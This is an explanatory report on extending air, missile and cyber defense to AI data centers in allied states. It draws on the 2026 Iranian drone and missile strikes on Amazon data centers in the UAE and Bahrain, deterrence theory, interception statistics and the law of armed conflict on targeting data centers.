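# Extending air, missile and cyber defense to allied AI data centers

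## What would it mean to defend an ally's compute site?

Defending an ally's AI data centers means using one state's weapons, soldiers and technical expertise to protect computing facilities on another state's territory. The patron is the stronger state that provides the protection, here usually the United States, and the host is the state where the facilities are located. The question became practical in March 2026, when Iranian strikes damaged three Amazon Web Services data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Bahrain.

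### What there is to defend

A compute site is a data center, or a campus of them, that trains or runs AI models, together with its power, cooling and network connections. Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College, writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, say a traditional data center uses about 20 megawatts, as much as 15,000 to 20,000 American homes. A cluster of 100,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computation, needs about 150 megawatts. (Their article prints "150,000 megawatts", but evidently means kilowatts.) A single training run may soon need a gigawatt, or 1,000 megawatts, enough to power a city. Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat, and some of the larger data centers use up to five million gallons of water a day.

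AI data centers typically cost $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, according to *Introducing the frontier data centers hub* by the research group Epoch AI. Computing hardware accounts for $30 billion of that, and land, buildings, labor, and mechanical and electrical equipment account for the rest. An attacker can target the chips, which are indoors, or the machinery that keeps them running, much of which is outdoors and costs far less. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) points out that losing cooling, transformers or generators can take a large cluster offline. Backup generators keep a site running through an ordinary blackout, but they don't help if the strike that cuts the power also sets them on fire.

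The owner also cannot hide the site or move it. The largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* tracks their progress from satellite images and building permits. A hostile government can track them at least as well. In April 2026, Iran's armed forces released a video that threatened Stargate UAE, a cluster under construction in Abu Dhabi, and included a map purporting to show its location. Two people familiar with the matter confirmed the location, which had not been public, to Reuters (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, 2026).

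### Why firms build in allied states

Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster, is the first phase of the UAE–US AI Campus, the most ambitious of these foreign projects. The two countries unveiled the campus in May 2025, during President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi. At 5 gigawatts, it would be the largest such deployment outside the United States, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). Reuters puts the price of the first phase at $30 billion, well below Epoch's typical figure, though the two figures may not cover the same costs. G42, an Emirati AI firm controlled by the country's national security adviser, is building the cluster, and the American companies OpenAI and Oracle will operate it with Nvidia's chips, according to mohamedbinzayed.ae's *Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE* (2025). The plan was for the first 200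 megawatts to start up in 2026.

Mona Yacoubian and Samuel Zabin's *If Compute is the New Oil*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) as the war approached, attributes the Gulf's appeal as a data center location to cheap energy, large reserves of capital and lighter regulation, in contrast to permitting delays and grid bottlenecks in the United States. Data centers consumed 4.4 percent of U.S. power in 2023, and forecasts had that share tripling by 2028. Brookings also cites local politics, noting that some American counties have stopped new data center construction altogether. Distance matters for inference because a nearby site answers users' queries faster. It matters much less for training, so a foreign training site has to compete on power, money and permits.

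In return for Nvidia's chips and other American technology, the UAE also agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in data centers in the United States.

Building AI data centers in the Gulf looks more like a choice than a necessity. Yacoubian and Zabin call the Gulf states increasingly indispensable to the growth of AI, but the evidence that they are convenient is stronger. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* calculates that 30 gigawatts of AI demand would equal about a quarter of Japan's generating capacity, half of France's and 90 percent of Britain's, and concludes that the United States and China will probably find the power more easily than other countries. Power is also limited in the UAE, where the Abu Dhabi campus at full size could draw as much as a quarter of the country's present demand, according to Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces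 its biggest test yet*. Brookings notes that American developers, despite their complaints, get connected to power about as fast as anyone in the world. That choice matters for defense because an attacker may doubt that a patron will fight for a facility it could have put in the United States.

Once the site exists, the patron has something to lose. Yacoubian and Zabin expect compute to bind Washington to the Gulf much as oil did, even though official strategy says the region is becoming less important. Brookings raises the possibility that concentrating training clusters abroad would lead to new American commitments to defend them. This could also happen outside the Gulf. Vogt and Kollars list an 840-megawatt Google campus in Norway, a $10 billion project near Stockholm and new data center hubs in southern Taiwan.

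### Denial and punishment

A patron can try to stop the weapons fired at a site, which is defense, or try to persuade the attacker not to fire, which is deterrence. Glenn Snyder, in *Deterrence and Defense* (1961), tried to bring the two into a single theory and drew a distinction that is still useful. Defense reduces an enemy's capability to do harm, while deterrence works on its intentions. Lawrence Freedman, in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a 2021 volume on deterrence, also credits Snyder with the distinction between deterrence by denial and deterrence by punishment. Denial discourages an attack by making it unlikely to succeed, and punishment does so by threatening retaliation.

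Suppose an Iranian commander is deciding whether to fire at Stargate UAE. Under a policy of denial, interceptors surround the campus, and spare transformers and a second cooling plant are ready for use. The commander expects to use up drones and missiles and leave the cluster running. Under a policy of punishment, the campus may have no defenses, but the United States has announced that it will respond to a strike by bombing Iranian launch units or an oil terminal. The commander expects to wreck the cluster but then suffer that retaliation.

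Aihito Yamashita, in *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War*, reproduces a simple model of that decision by the political scientist Alexander George. Deterrence is likely to hold when the attacker believes that

p(C + R) > (1 − p)B

where p is the probability that the defender responds, C the attacker's cost, R the damage it expects to suffer and B what it gains if the attack comes off. Rearranged, p must exceed B / (B + C + R). Put in some invented numbers. If the attacker values the destruction of the site at 10 and retaliation would cost it 30, a response need only be more than 25 percent likely. If it risks nothing but a salvo of cheap drones worth 2, the defense has to work more than 83 percent of the time. In Yamashita's account punishment generally combines a low probability with heavy damage, and denial a high probability with light damage.

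The model fits a data center imperfectly because it assumes that an attacker who meets a response gains nothing. That holds when interceptors stop the missiles, but not when the response is retaliation, since bombing a launch site does not repair a transformer hall. An attacker who keeps the gain of 10 either way will hold back only if the chance of suffering the threatened loss of 30 is greater than one in three, so the threat has to be more believable than George's formula implies.

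The main difficulty in defending an ally's site is convincing attackers that the promise to defend it is real. Extended deterrence means deterring attacks on an ally instead of on oneself. Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation, in the same volume as Freedman, gives two reasons why it is harder. The patron must project force over thousands of miles, often to a place much closer to the aggressor than to itself. And an aggressor can be nearly certain that a state will defend its own territory but may doubt a promise to defend a third party. Cold War strategists asked whether the United States would sacrifice New York for Paris. Even NATO's Article 5 commits each member only to such action "as it deems necessary". American ownership does not remove the problem, because a strike on a cluster that OpenAI and Oracle operate with American chips in Abu Dhabi would still be a strike on Emirati soil,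 not on the United States.

Mazarr writes that most of the classic studies find denial more reliable than punishment. An aggressor can see forces in its path, but it can convince itself that a threat is empty. Interceptors are also still useful if deterrence fails. Yet Snyder himself thought there was no sharp line between denial and punishment. A missile battery with an American crew combines the two, since it can shoot down what comes at the site, and the deaths of its crew could draw the United States into the war. Denial would also weaken Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposed regime in which states deter one another's bids for superintelligence by threatening sabotage, because that threat works only if an enemy can still damage the sites.

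### The layers of a defense

Layered air defense combines several kinds of interceptor, each for different ranges, altitudes and threats, because no single weapon stops everything an enemy might send.

The highest layer of missile defense in the Gulf is Terminal High Altitude Area Defense, or THAAD. It is designed for ballistic missiles, which climb steeply and then fall toward their targets at great speed. Its interceptors destroy these missiles by colliding with them in the last phase of flight, inside or just outside the atmosphere. The Congressional Research Service's *The Terminal High Altitude Area Defense (THAAD) System* (2026) gives its reported reach as 150 to 200 kilometers. A battery has about 90 soldiers, six truck-mounted launchers carrying 48 interceptors in total, a large radar and a fire-control unit. THAAD cannot intercept drones or cruise missiles because they fly far too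 low.

Patriot intercepts targets at lower altitudes and works against more kinds of target. Its radar has a range of more than 150 kilometers and can track up to 100 objects at once, according to Reuters' *What is the Patriot missile system and why are supplies depleted worldwide?* (2026). One family of its interceptors explodes near the target, and the newer PAC-3 family hits it directly. Together they can shoot down aircraft, cruise missiles and ballistic missiles. Qatar and Saudi Arabia operate Patriot themselves, and the United States has approved interceptor sales to Bahrain, Kuwait, Qatar and the UAE. A patron can therefore extend protection by selling interceptors as well as by sending its own troops.

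The defenses closest to the site are guns, small missiles, interceptor drones, and jammers that cut a weapon's radio link or satellite navigation. Their main targets are one-way attack drones such as the Iranian Shahed-136, cheap uncrewed aircraft that destroy themselves on the target. Reuters reports that planners in the UAE are adding interceptors and jamming equipment to the design of the Abu Dhabi campus. They are also considering passive protection, which reduces damage without shooting, in the form of blast-resistant concrete, backup power and cooling, and underground halls.

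Cyber defense guards against intruders, who may want the site to keep working. An intruder might steal a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that make the model what it is. They are the most valuable thing in the building. An intruder might also sabotage equipment or keep hidden access in order to watch or manipulate the AI systems. Brookings counts all of these among the dangers of building abroad. Air defenses protect against missiles in wartime, but they can't stop this kind of theft, which goes on in peacetime and may leave no visible damage.

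The label "AI-enabled" covers three different things in air, missile and cyber defense. The first is command software that combines data from many radars and cameras into a single picture and proposes which weapon should engage which target. The U.S. Army's Integrated Air and Missile Defense Battle Command System does this by linking different types of sensors and launchers, though software can do much of this work with fixed rules and no machine learning. The second is an interceptor that guides itself, such as a small drone that recognizes its target by camera in the last seconds of flight, when it no longer needs a pilot or a radio link. The third is the use of AI models to find and repair software flaws before an intruder gets in. Better command software may save interceptors by assigning them well, but the battery still needs enough interceptors to fire.

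### One site or a whole area

The short-range weapons and the jammers defend a single site, while THAAD defends a wide area. A patron cannreally give THAAD to a data center, because a battery with that reach also covers any nearby cities, refineries and air bases. The U.S. Army has eight THAAD batteries, so its commanders place them where they protect many things at once. Patriot covers more than a single site but less than THAAD does. It protects less ground than its radar range suggests, because an interceptor must reach a falling missile in time, and its coverage depends heavily on where the crew parks the launchers.

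The amount of defense the campus needs depends on its layout. The original plan put all 5 gigawatts on about 26 square kilometers, equivalent to a square roughly five kilometers on a side, which one ring of short-range weapons might cover. Since the Iranian attacks, Emirati officials have leaned toward a network of data centers across the country, with only the first phase staying largely as it was, four of Reuters' sources said. G42 maintains that work is progressing as planned. Dispersal reduces the damage from a single strike, but every new location needs its own guns, jammers and crews, although the existing upper layers of defense may cover several locations.

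The first phase is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and has been targeted by Iran during the war. Any Patriot or THAAD battery that covers the cluster is likely to cover the base too, and when interceptors run short, someone has to decide which of the two to protect.

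## What happened to the data centers Iran attacked in 2026?

On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, as The Stack reported. Iran launched hundreds of drones and missiles at neighboring states the same day. Before dawn on March 1, Iranian Shahed drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centers in the UAE. Soon afterwards, a drone came down near a third AWS data center, in Bahrain, and damaged it. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, a legal analysis from that month, leaves open whether the drone in Bahrain narrowly missed the data center or had another target.

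AWS rents computing power and storage to other organizations. The three sites were ordinary cloud facilities, which run things like banking apps, not huge AI clusters like Stargate UAE. The attacks on them are still the best available evidence of what happens when weapons hit a modern data center. Joseph Jarnecki and Noah Sylvia of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defense think tank, wrote in *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* that nobody had used physical force against the public cloud before.

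### Fire, power and water

Amazon at first reported only that "objects" had struck a data center in the UAE, causing sparks and a fire. It named drones as the cause almost 36 hours after it first reported a disruption. Its March 2 notice, quoted in w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes amidst war* (2026), listed structural damage, interrupted power and water damage from firefighting.

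Much of the harm came after the impact. According to one of Amazon's first notices, quoted in CRN's *‘Objects’ Strike, Spark Fire At AWS Data Center In The Middle East*, the fire department shut off power to the building and its generators while it fought the fire. Servers that the explosion had not touched also lost power, and water used to fight the fire damaged more equipment. Amazon warned that recovery would be slow and began looking for ways to restore services through software without waiting for the buildings to be repaired.

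People in the UAE lost access to banking, payment, food-delivery and ride-hailing apps. On March 3, w.media counted at least 25 AWS services down and another 34 working poorly. The UAE sites were still not working normally on March 11.

### Why the backups failed

AWS divides each region of its network into availability zones. A zone is one or more data centers isolated from the other zones, so a fire or power cut in one should not affect the rest. A customer who spreads an application over several zones can expect it to survive the loss of one. The UAE region has three zones, and the March strikes badly impaired two of them. The third kept working, but some of its services faltered because they depended on the other two.

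The design works well as long as zones fail independently. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each of three zones has a 1 percent chance of failing in a given year, independent of the others. The chance of losing at least two in the same year is then about 0.03 percent. Now suppose instead that the only danger is a war, which has a 1 percent chance of breaking out in a given year and would give each zone a 50 percent chance of being hit. Each zone's yearly risk falls to 0.5 percent, but the chance of losing at least two rises to 0.5 percent, about 17 times what it was, because one war can hit all three.

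Amazon later acknowledged that the damage in Bahrain "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand." CircleID's *AWS Says Iran Strikes Caused Permanent Customer Data Loss* concludes that customers need copies outside the region to protect against this kind of failure. In March, Amazon had urged customers to restore their systems from remote backups, "ideally in Europe", according to 404 Media. Murat Kantarcioglu, a computer scientist at Virginia Tech, told Jones (2026), in *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war*, that distant copies are the cheapest protection, but that many customers keep theirs in the same region because moving data within it costs less.

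Distant copies would do less for an AI compute site. A bank that loses its data center needs its records and a modest number of servers somewhere else. An AI developer can cheaply store a model's weights on another continent, but it cannot resume a training run or serve millions of users there without a comparable number of unused chips, which for a gigawatt cluster means another gigawatt of capacity. Those chips are hard to find. Justin Copie, who runs a company that works with AWS, complained after the strikes that people don't realize how scarce computing capacity is.

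### Threats and further strikes

On March 11 a strike hit a data center in Tehran linked to Bank Sepah, which held salary data for Iran's army and the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a separate military force. Emily Harding writes in CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare* that the strike disrupted soldiers' pay. The same day, a news outlet affiliated with the IRGC published a list of 29 "tech targets" in Bahrain, Israel, Qatar and the UAE. Six belonged to IBM, five each to AWS and Microsoft, four to Google, and three each to Nvidia, Oracle and Palantir.

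The IRGC issued a broader threat around the start of April. TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) reported that it accused Nvidia, Microsoft, Intel, Apple, Google, Meta, Oracle and other American companies of supporting military operations against Iran, and told their employees to leave their workplaces. Daily Sabah's *Iran strike hits Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain* reported that an Iranian strike hit an Amazon facility there a day after such a threat. Amazon declined to discuss the strike, but in April a second availability zone in Bahrain failed, and the whole cloud region went offline.

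Iran threatened Stargate UAE on April 3, in the video with the map of the campus. Small Wars Journal's *Iran's Stargate Threat* (2026) reports that Brigadier General Ebrahim Zolfaghari of the IRGC said Iran would attack if the United States carried out President Trump's threat to bomb Iranian power and desalination plants. Iran was itself trying to practice deterrence by punishment, with an American-backed data center as the target. Air defenses around the campus would protect the chips and also weaken one of the threats that Iran uses to restrain American bombing.

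Fighting resumed in July after the April ceasefire. On July 21 the IRGC announced that it had destroyed Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain with several cruise missiles. It described the attack as retaliation for an American strike on the Darkhovin nuclear power plant, which is still under construction. In a Telegram post, it also justified the attack by saying that Amazon provides cloud services for American military intelligence.

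Iran almost certainly hit two Amazon sites in Bahrain, but whether it destroyed them is uncertain. Bloomberg found damage at both sites in images from the European Space Agency's Sentinel-2 satellites, according to OODA Loop's *Amazon Data Centers Hit in Iran Strikes, Satellite Images Show*. The resolution was too low to show how bad the damage was. Sharper images do show heavy damage, but they came from the IRGC itself. The conflict monitor Armed Conflict Location and Event Data recorded strikes on one site on July 18 and 21 and on the other on July 24, ICTbusiness reported. By early August, Iran and the United States had together attacked at least five data centers in the Gulf region, including one in Iran, according to a CNN count republished in Egypt Independent's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026).

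### The state of the sites

In March, Harding judged the physical damage moderate and the disruption extensive. But on September 15, AWS announced that it could not recover any data or resources that customers had kept only in Bahrain or only in one of its three UAE zones. It was still working on the other two UAE zones, including the one that had been operating normally in early March. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) reports that most customers had already moved by then, using backups or other workarounds. Amazon has not published how much data it lost or how many customers lost data.

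Amazon set no date for reopening either region. It is replacing equipment in the UAE and promised news "in the coming months", and it postponed its next update on Bahrain until early 2027. The UAE outage began with drone strikes on a single morning and has lasted more than nine months, though the continuing war must account for some of the delay. Bahrain was struck again later, so the effect of the first strike there can't be isolated.

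The threats have continued. In October, Iranian state media warned that further American attacks could endanger data centers, AI facilities and undersea cables across the region, according to Press TV's *Inside America's $2 trillion digital footprint in West Asia* (2026). On November 30, Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, told CNN that Iran could cause the "greatest economic crisis of the century" by attacking American-linked data centers. Cook's *Iran threatens US-owned data centers* (2026) quotes his reason: "The heart of the U.S. economy is now right under our feet." According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Iran threatens to target US data centers in Middle East*, the threat covered AI sites still under construction and applied if Washington resumed military action, which implies that the fighting had paused again by then.

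### Why Iran attacked them

Jarnecki and Sylvia think it "highly likely" that Iran hit the UAE data centers on purpose. Since the war began, Iran had struck other targets in the Gulf with fair precision, and its drones are easily accurate enough to hit a building as large as a data center. They suggest three possible motives and Iran could have had all three.

- Iran could impose costs. The strikes damaged the Gulf states' reputation as a safe place to invest, used up their air defenses, and hurt the technology companies that drive the American stock market.
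- It could hope to disrupt military computing, or at least learn something about it. Jarnecki and Sylvia doubt that Iran knew whether American or Israeli forces used these particular buildings, so it could not have counted on this.
- It could disrupt daily life. When payment apps stop working, people far from any military base feel the war.

Harding also reads the strikes as a strategic decision, in line with Iran's attacks on energy infrastructure.

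Dennis Murphy, a doctoral student at Georgia Tech who studies technology and international security, is less sure that Iran singled out data centers. Writing in Asia Times, Murphy points out that Iran fired thousands of missiles and drones at the UAE. Defenders intercepted most of them, and the two drones that hit data centers were a small share of those that reached civilian targets, including airports and hotels. Data centers are large and fairly fragile, and these had no air defenses of their own. Murphy writes that they may have been targets of opportunity.

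Both sides agree that Iran deliberately hit the data centers in the UAE with drones, and Murphy also calls this the first deliberate wartime attack on commercial data centers. They disagree only about whether Iran set out to attack data centers, or set out to punish the UAE and found that data centers were easy to hit.

The evidence does not settle why Iran chose the data centers it struck on March 1. The accuracy of the drones shows only that Iran could choose its targets. The list of 29 targets appeared ten days after the strikes, so Iran may have drawn it up only after seeing how much trouble two drones had caused. The IRGC claimed it attacked to identify the data centers' role in supporting enemy military activity, but as Just Security's analysis observes, it is unclear how an explosion could reveal that.

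The later attacks look much more deliberate. Iran named the companies it meant to hit, struck Amazon in Bahrain in April and struck there again in July. Amazon's Bahrain region had been offline for months by then, so the July cruise missiles could not interrupt its public cloud services, but they could destroy equipment Amazon might have repaired and warn other American companies of what to expect. Most likely, Iran took an easy opportunity in March and then adopted such attacks as a policy.

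Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) partly blames Washington, arguing that it made investment in these facilities a test of loyalty and then used them for military purposes. This account agrees with Iran's stated reason for the July attack. Public evidence shows that the American military relies on Amazon's cloud, but not that it used the buildings Iran hit.

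The motive affects how much defense a site needs. An attacker looking for easy targets may go elsewhere if it sees a few guns and jammers, but one determined to hit Amazon will send more or better weapons. Iran had moved from drones to cruise missiles by July.

### Did the strikes achieve their aim?

Soliman (2026), in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans*, argues that Iran attacked the data centers deliberately, to make investors doubt the Gulf's stability, and that it failed. The Gulf still has cheap energy and governments that can wait decades for a return on their investments. It is also close to users in South Asia, who get a reply from a Gulf data center in 25 to 40 milliseconds, compared with 150 to 200 from the American East Coast. Soliman, a senior fellow at the Middle East Institute in Washington, also cites the UAE's ambassador, who said in May that his country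 was "doubling down" on American technology, and an American investor that is proceeding with a $20 billion data center partnership in Qatar.

The argument is stronger for the Gulf governments than for the American companies. Soliman concedes that the companies tolerate less risk, that some are waiting to see how the war ends, and that an exchange of strikes on power plants could undo the energy advantage. The article also dates from May 22, before the July strikes and before Amazon gave up on the data in Bahrain. OpenAI had still not signed a lease at the Abu Dhabi campus by September, more than a year after the announcement, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. The war may not be the reason for the delay.

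Soliman also judges the strikes against only one possible aim, stopping the Gulf from building data centers. Iran has not done that, but if it wanted to disrupt banking or put Amazon's Bahrain region out of service, it succeeded. The conditional threats of April and November were meant instead to restrain the United States, and for that Iran needs the Gulf to have valuable data centers it can threaten.

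### When is a data center a lawful target?

The law of armed conflict applies to both sides in a war, whichever of them started it. Iran, Israel and the United States have not joined the 1977 treaty that sets out the main rules on targets, but Just Security's analysis explains that customary law binds them to much the same ones. An attacker may aim only at military objectives, and everything else is civilian. To count as a military objective, an object has to pass two tests:

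1. By its nature, location, purpose or use, it makes an effective contribution to military action.
2. Destroying, capturing or neutralizing it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances of the time.

Whether a commercial data center passes the first test depends mostly on its present and planned use. One that stores military intelligence, supports the planning of operations or runs military AI systems passes, while one that only holds personnel records for civilian officials such as park rangers does not. Past use is not enough, so having once trained a military model would not qualify a data center that no longer has anything to do with that model.

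A data center is a lawful target only if that particular building is serving the military or is about to, even if its owner has military contracts. Amazon, for example, shares in the Pentagon's $9 billion Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability program. Pentagon rules generally require contractors to keep military data in the United States or on American bases unless an official authorizes an exception. Just Security's analysis considers military AI processing a more likely use of the Gulf sites than military storage, because a nearby data center responds faster, but it found no public evidence of either.

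An attacker that doubts whether an object is civilian must presume that it is, so Iran could not lawfully bomb a data center to find out what was in it. If no military was using the Amazon sites or about to use them, the strikes were illegal. The July attack is even harder to justify because destroying a site that was already offline brings little military advantage unless an enemy was likely to use it again, and retaliation for a strike on a power plant is not a military advantage. The same two tests apply to the Bank Sepah strike, where the attacker would have to show that interrupting soldiers' pay weakened Iran's forces in a definite way.

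Many data centers serve both soldiers and civilians. Under the prevailing view, military use makes the whole building a military objective, but the rule of proportionality still forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. Governments and lawyers disagree about whether that harm includes damage to civilian servers in the building. The United States and Israel hold that it does not, because an indivisible military objective has no civilian part. The International Committee of the Red Cross would count that damage and would require the attacker to spare the servers where feasible, for instance by using a cyber operation instead of a bomb. The American view would therefore give Iran more freedom to attack American companies' data centers than the Red Cross view does.

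Backups also affect the calculation, because if an army keeps its data in several places, destroying one gains the attacker little and the same civilian harm is more likely to be excessive. Inconvenience to civilians, such as a banking app that won't open, does not count as harm, but foreseeable deaths after a hospital loses its records would. Lawyers have not settled whether data itself is an object that the law protects. An attacker will rarely know enough to weigh military gain against civilian harm properly, since cloud companies don't publish which customers use which buildings. For the same reason, Just Security's analysis reaches no final verdict on the March strikes.

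Harding expects states like Iran and Russia to ignore such distinctions. Even so, the law requires the host and the patron to take feasible steps to protect civilians from attacks. They can keep military work out of commercial data centers altogether, as South Korea does with a separate defense data center. They can also put it in physically separate facilities, or at least keep it away from hospital and banking systems. A patron that runs its own military AI on an ally's commercial cluster may have a stronger reason to defend the site, but it also gives the enemy a better legal case for attacking it.

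## How much of an attack can layered air defense stop?

*The Eroding Shield* (Cicurel, 2026), a report from the American think tank JINSA, estimates that layered air defense stopped more than 90 percent of the missiles and drones that Iran fired in the opening weeks of the 2026 war. Two of the drones that got through crippled two of Amazon's three zones in the UAE.

### One missile, step by step

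Take a ballistic missile that Iran fires at Abu Dhabi. Missiles reach the UAE, Kuwait, Bahrain and Qatar in three to ten minutes, according to Cicurel, compared with twelve to fifteen for Israel. In that time the defenders have to do six things:

1. Detect it. Satellites pick up the launch but don't follow the missile through its whole flight, so a long-range radar has to find it as it climbs.
2. Track it. A more precise radar measures its position again and again, and software works out where it will come down. THAAD uses a truck-towed radar called the AN/TPY-2 for this.
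3. Identify it. On March 1, with Iranian weapons and American jets in the same crowded sky, Kuwaiti air defenses shot down three American F-15E fighters.
4. Choose a weapon. THAAD gets the first chance because it reaches highest, and Patriot can try for whatever THAAD misses.
5. Fire. Standard practice is to fire two interceptors at each missile, as Feldstein (2026), in *The Unintended Consequences of Iran’s Asymmetric Strategy and America’s AI War*, notes.
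6. Check the result, and fire again if the missile is still coming and there is time.

The last step is often impossible in the Gulf. A crew that waits to see whether its first interceptor hit may not have time to fire a second. This is one reason to fire both at once.

### Why drones are a different problem

Gulf and American forces put Patriot batteries around major bases and ports, and kept the few THAAD batteries for the most valuable areas. In the UAE's defenses, THAAD works at altitudes of roughly 40 to 150 kilometers and Patriot's PAC-3 works below that, according to Fainberg and Fadlon's *The UAE’s First Sustained Air Defense Stress Test*. Medium-range South Korean and Israeli systems form the next layer down, and short-range systems such as the Russian Pantsir and the Emirati SkyKnight form the lowest.

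A Shahed drone flies far below the altitudes at which THAAD can intercept targets. Patriot can hit one, but the Earth's curvature may keep its radar from detecting the drone until it is close. Over flat ground, a radar's line of sight to a target extends about 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂) kilometers, where h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the antenna and the target in meters. For an antenna at 5 meters and a drone at 50 meters, that is 38 kilometers. The same radar has a line of sight to a missile at an altitude of 50 kilometers from more than 900 kilometers away, though it needs enough power to detect the missile at that distance. Hills and buildings can block the view of the drone until it is even closer, and a radar that filters out slow objects to exclude birds and cars may filter out the drone too.

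Crews also need to save their Patriots for ballistic missiles. Mark Cancian and Chris Park report in *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* that the Gulf states generally don't use Patriots on drones, relying instead on helicopters, fighter aircraft and short-range ground weapons. These defenses have to be near the drone's path, and the data centers that burned had none of their own.

### The leakage calculation

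Let p be the kill probability, the chance that one interceptor destroys its target. If k interceptors go after the same missile and each succeeds or fails independently, the missile survives with probability

(1 − p)^k

If each interceptor has an 80 percent chance of stopping a missile (p = 0.8) and defenders fire two at each missile, the chance that a given missile gets through is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, or 4 percent. In an attack of 50 missiles, two get through on average, and the chance that none does is 0.96^50, or about 13 percent. Firing a third interceptor at each missile would raise that chance to 67 percent but would take 150 interceptors, more than three full THAAD batteries carry.

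Crews can stop as many missiles with fewer interceptors if they have time to check whether the first shot hit. If they fire one interceptor and send a second only after a miss, leakage is still 4 percent, but they use 1.2 interceptors per missile on average instead of two. Against 50 missiles, that saves about 40 interceptors.

The value of p is uncertain. *How Did Israel's Missile Defense Perform in the "12-Day War"?* estimates it at 80 to 90 percent for Israel's upper-tier Arrow interceptors, based on engagements in 2024. Arms Control Wonk's *A Firstful of Interceptors* gives reason for doubt. It analyzed a video of Iran's October 2024 attack on Israel and found that about 165 of the 180 missiles that reached the middle of their flight got past the upper tier, which therefore stopped at most about 15. That share isn't a kill probability, since Israel may have fired at only some of the missiles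 and the lower layers had yet to engage. But it shows that a layer can stop a much smaller share of an attack than its interceptors' estimated kill probability would suggest.

The assumption that shots fail independently is even bigger. Interceptors fired at the same missile usually depend on the same radar track, and if the track is wrong they all miss. If this happens with one missile in ten, and each shot at the other nine works 89 percent of the time, a single shot still succeeds 80 percent of the time overall, as before. But two shots now let 11 percent of missiles through instead of 4, and a third only lowers that to 10. If the fault is instead a dead radar that spoils the whole engagement, there is a one-in-ten chance that all 50 missiles get through.

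The calculation also fails if an attacker saturates the defense by sending more weapons at once than it can handle. A THAAD battery with 48 interceptors can fire two at each of 24 missiles. If 50 arrive before the crew can reload, 26 face no interceptor, and the average number that get through rises from 2 to 27.

### The record of 2026

Gulf defense ministries published most of the interception figures, and the most complete set covers roughly the first nine days. Hit 96.7, an Emirati radio station, carried the UAE ministry's figures, and Reuters reporters Mills and Hirtenstein compiled Qatar's and Bahrain's. Kuwait's figures come from Al Arabiya's *Iran’s drone and missile attacks on Gulf countries in numbers* (2026). Saudi Arabia's come from Zawya and cover a longer period.

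| Host and period | Weapon | Detected | Intercepted | Landed | Carried by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE, to March 8 | Ballistic missiles | 238 | 221 (93%) | 2, and 15 in the sea | Hit 96.7 |
| UAE, to March 8 | Drones | 1,422 | 1,342 (94%) | 80 | Hit 96.7 |
| UAE, to March 8 | Cruise missiles | 8 | 8 | 0 | Hit 96.7 |
| Qatar, to about March 9 | Ballistic missiles | 127 | 118 (93%) | Not given | Mills and Hirtenstein |
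| Qatar, to about March 9 | Drones | 63 | 47 (75%) | Not given | Mills and Hirtenstein |
| Qatar, to about March 9 | Cruise missiles | 7 | 7 | 0 | Mills and Hirtenstein |
| Bahrain, to about March 9 | Missiles | Not given | 105 | Not given | Mills and Hirtenstein |
| Bahrain, to about March 9 | Drones | Not given | 176 | Not given | Mills and Hirtenstein |
| Kuwait, to March 4 | Ballistic missiles | 178 | 178 | Not given | Al Arabiya |
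| Kuwait, to March 4 | Drones | 384 | 384 | Not given | Al Arabiya |
| Saudi Arabia, from March 3 | Missiles | Not given | 95 | Not given | Zawya |
| Saudi Arabia, from March 3 | Drones | Not given | 799 | Not given | Zawya |

The UAE's figures are the most useful because they separate weapons that landed on its territory from those that fell in the sea. Fewer than 1 percent of the ballistic missiles landed on Emirati territory, compared with almost 6 percent of the drones, a rate about seven times as high. The expensive upper layers worked against the ballistic missiles but weren't built to stop drones.

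Bahrain and Saudi Arabia published only their successes, so we can't calculate their interception rates. Kuwait's numbers conflict. Al Arabiya listed 178 missiles by March 4, all intercepted, but several days later Mills and Hirtenstein reported only 120 detected. A running total can't shrink, so either the two counts cover different periods or one of them is wrong.

The UAE also stopped publishing interceptions after March 9, as Cancian and Park point out. By its final count before the April ceasefire, its defenses had "engaged" 537 ballistic missiles, 26 cruise missiles and 2,256 drones, according to Aletihad's *UAE air defences engage 17 ballistic missiles, 35 UAVs* (2026). Fainberg and Fadlon count all of these as interceptions and put the UAE's success rate consistently above 95 percent. The ministry's figures for the first nine days give a slightly lower rate, and there is no public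 rate for the following month.

Regional totals are also hard to reconcile. The Jerusalem Post reported that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of U.S. Central Command, told Congress in May that American and partner forces had intercepted more than 6,000 drones and 1,500 ballistic missiles. But Feldstein counts over 1,300 missiles and more than 4,400 drone attacks launched by Iran before the ceasefire, which is fewer than the interceptions Cooper reported. Part of the difference may come from counting an attack by several drones as one.

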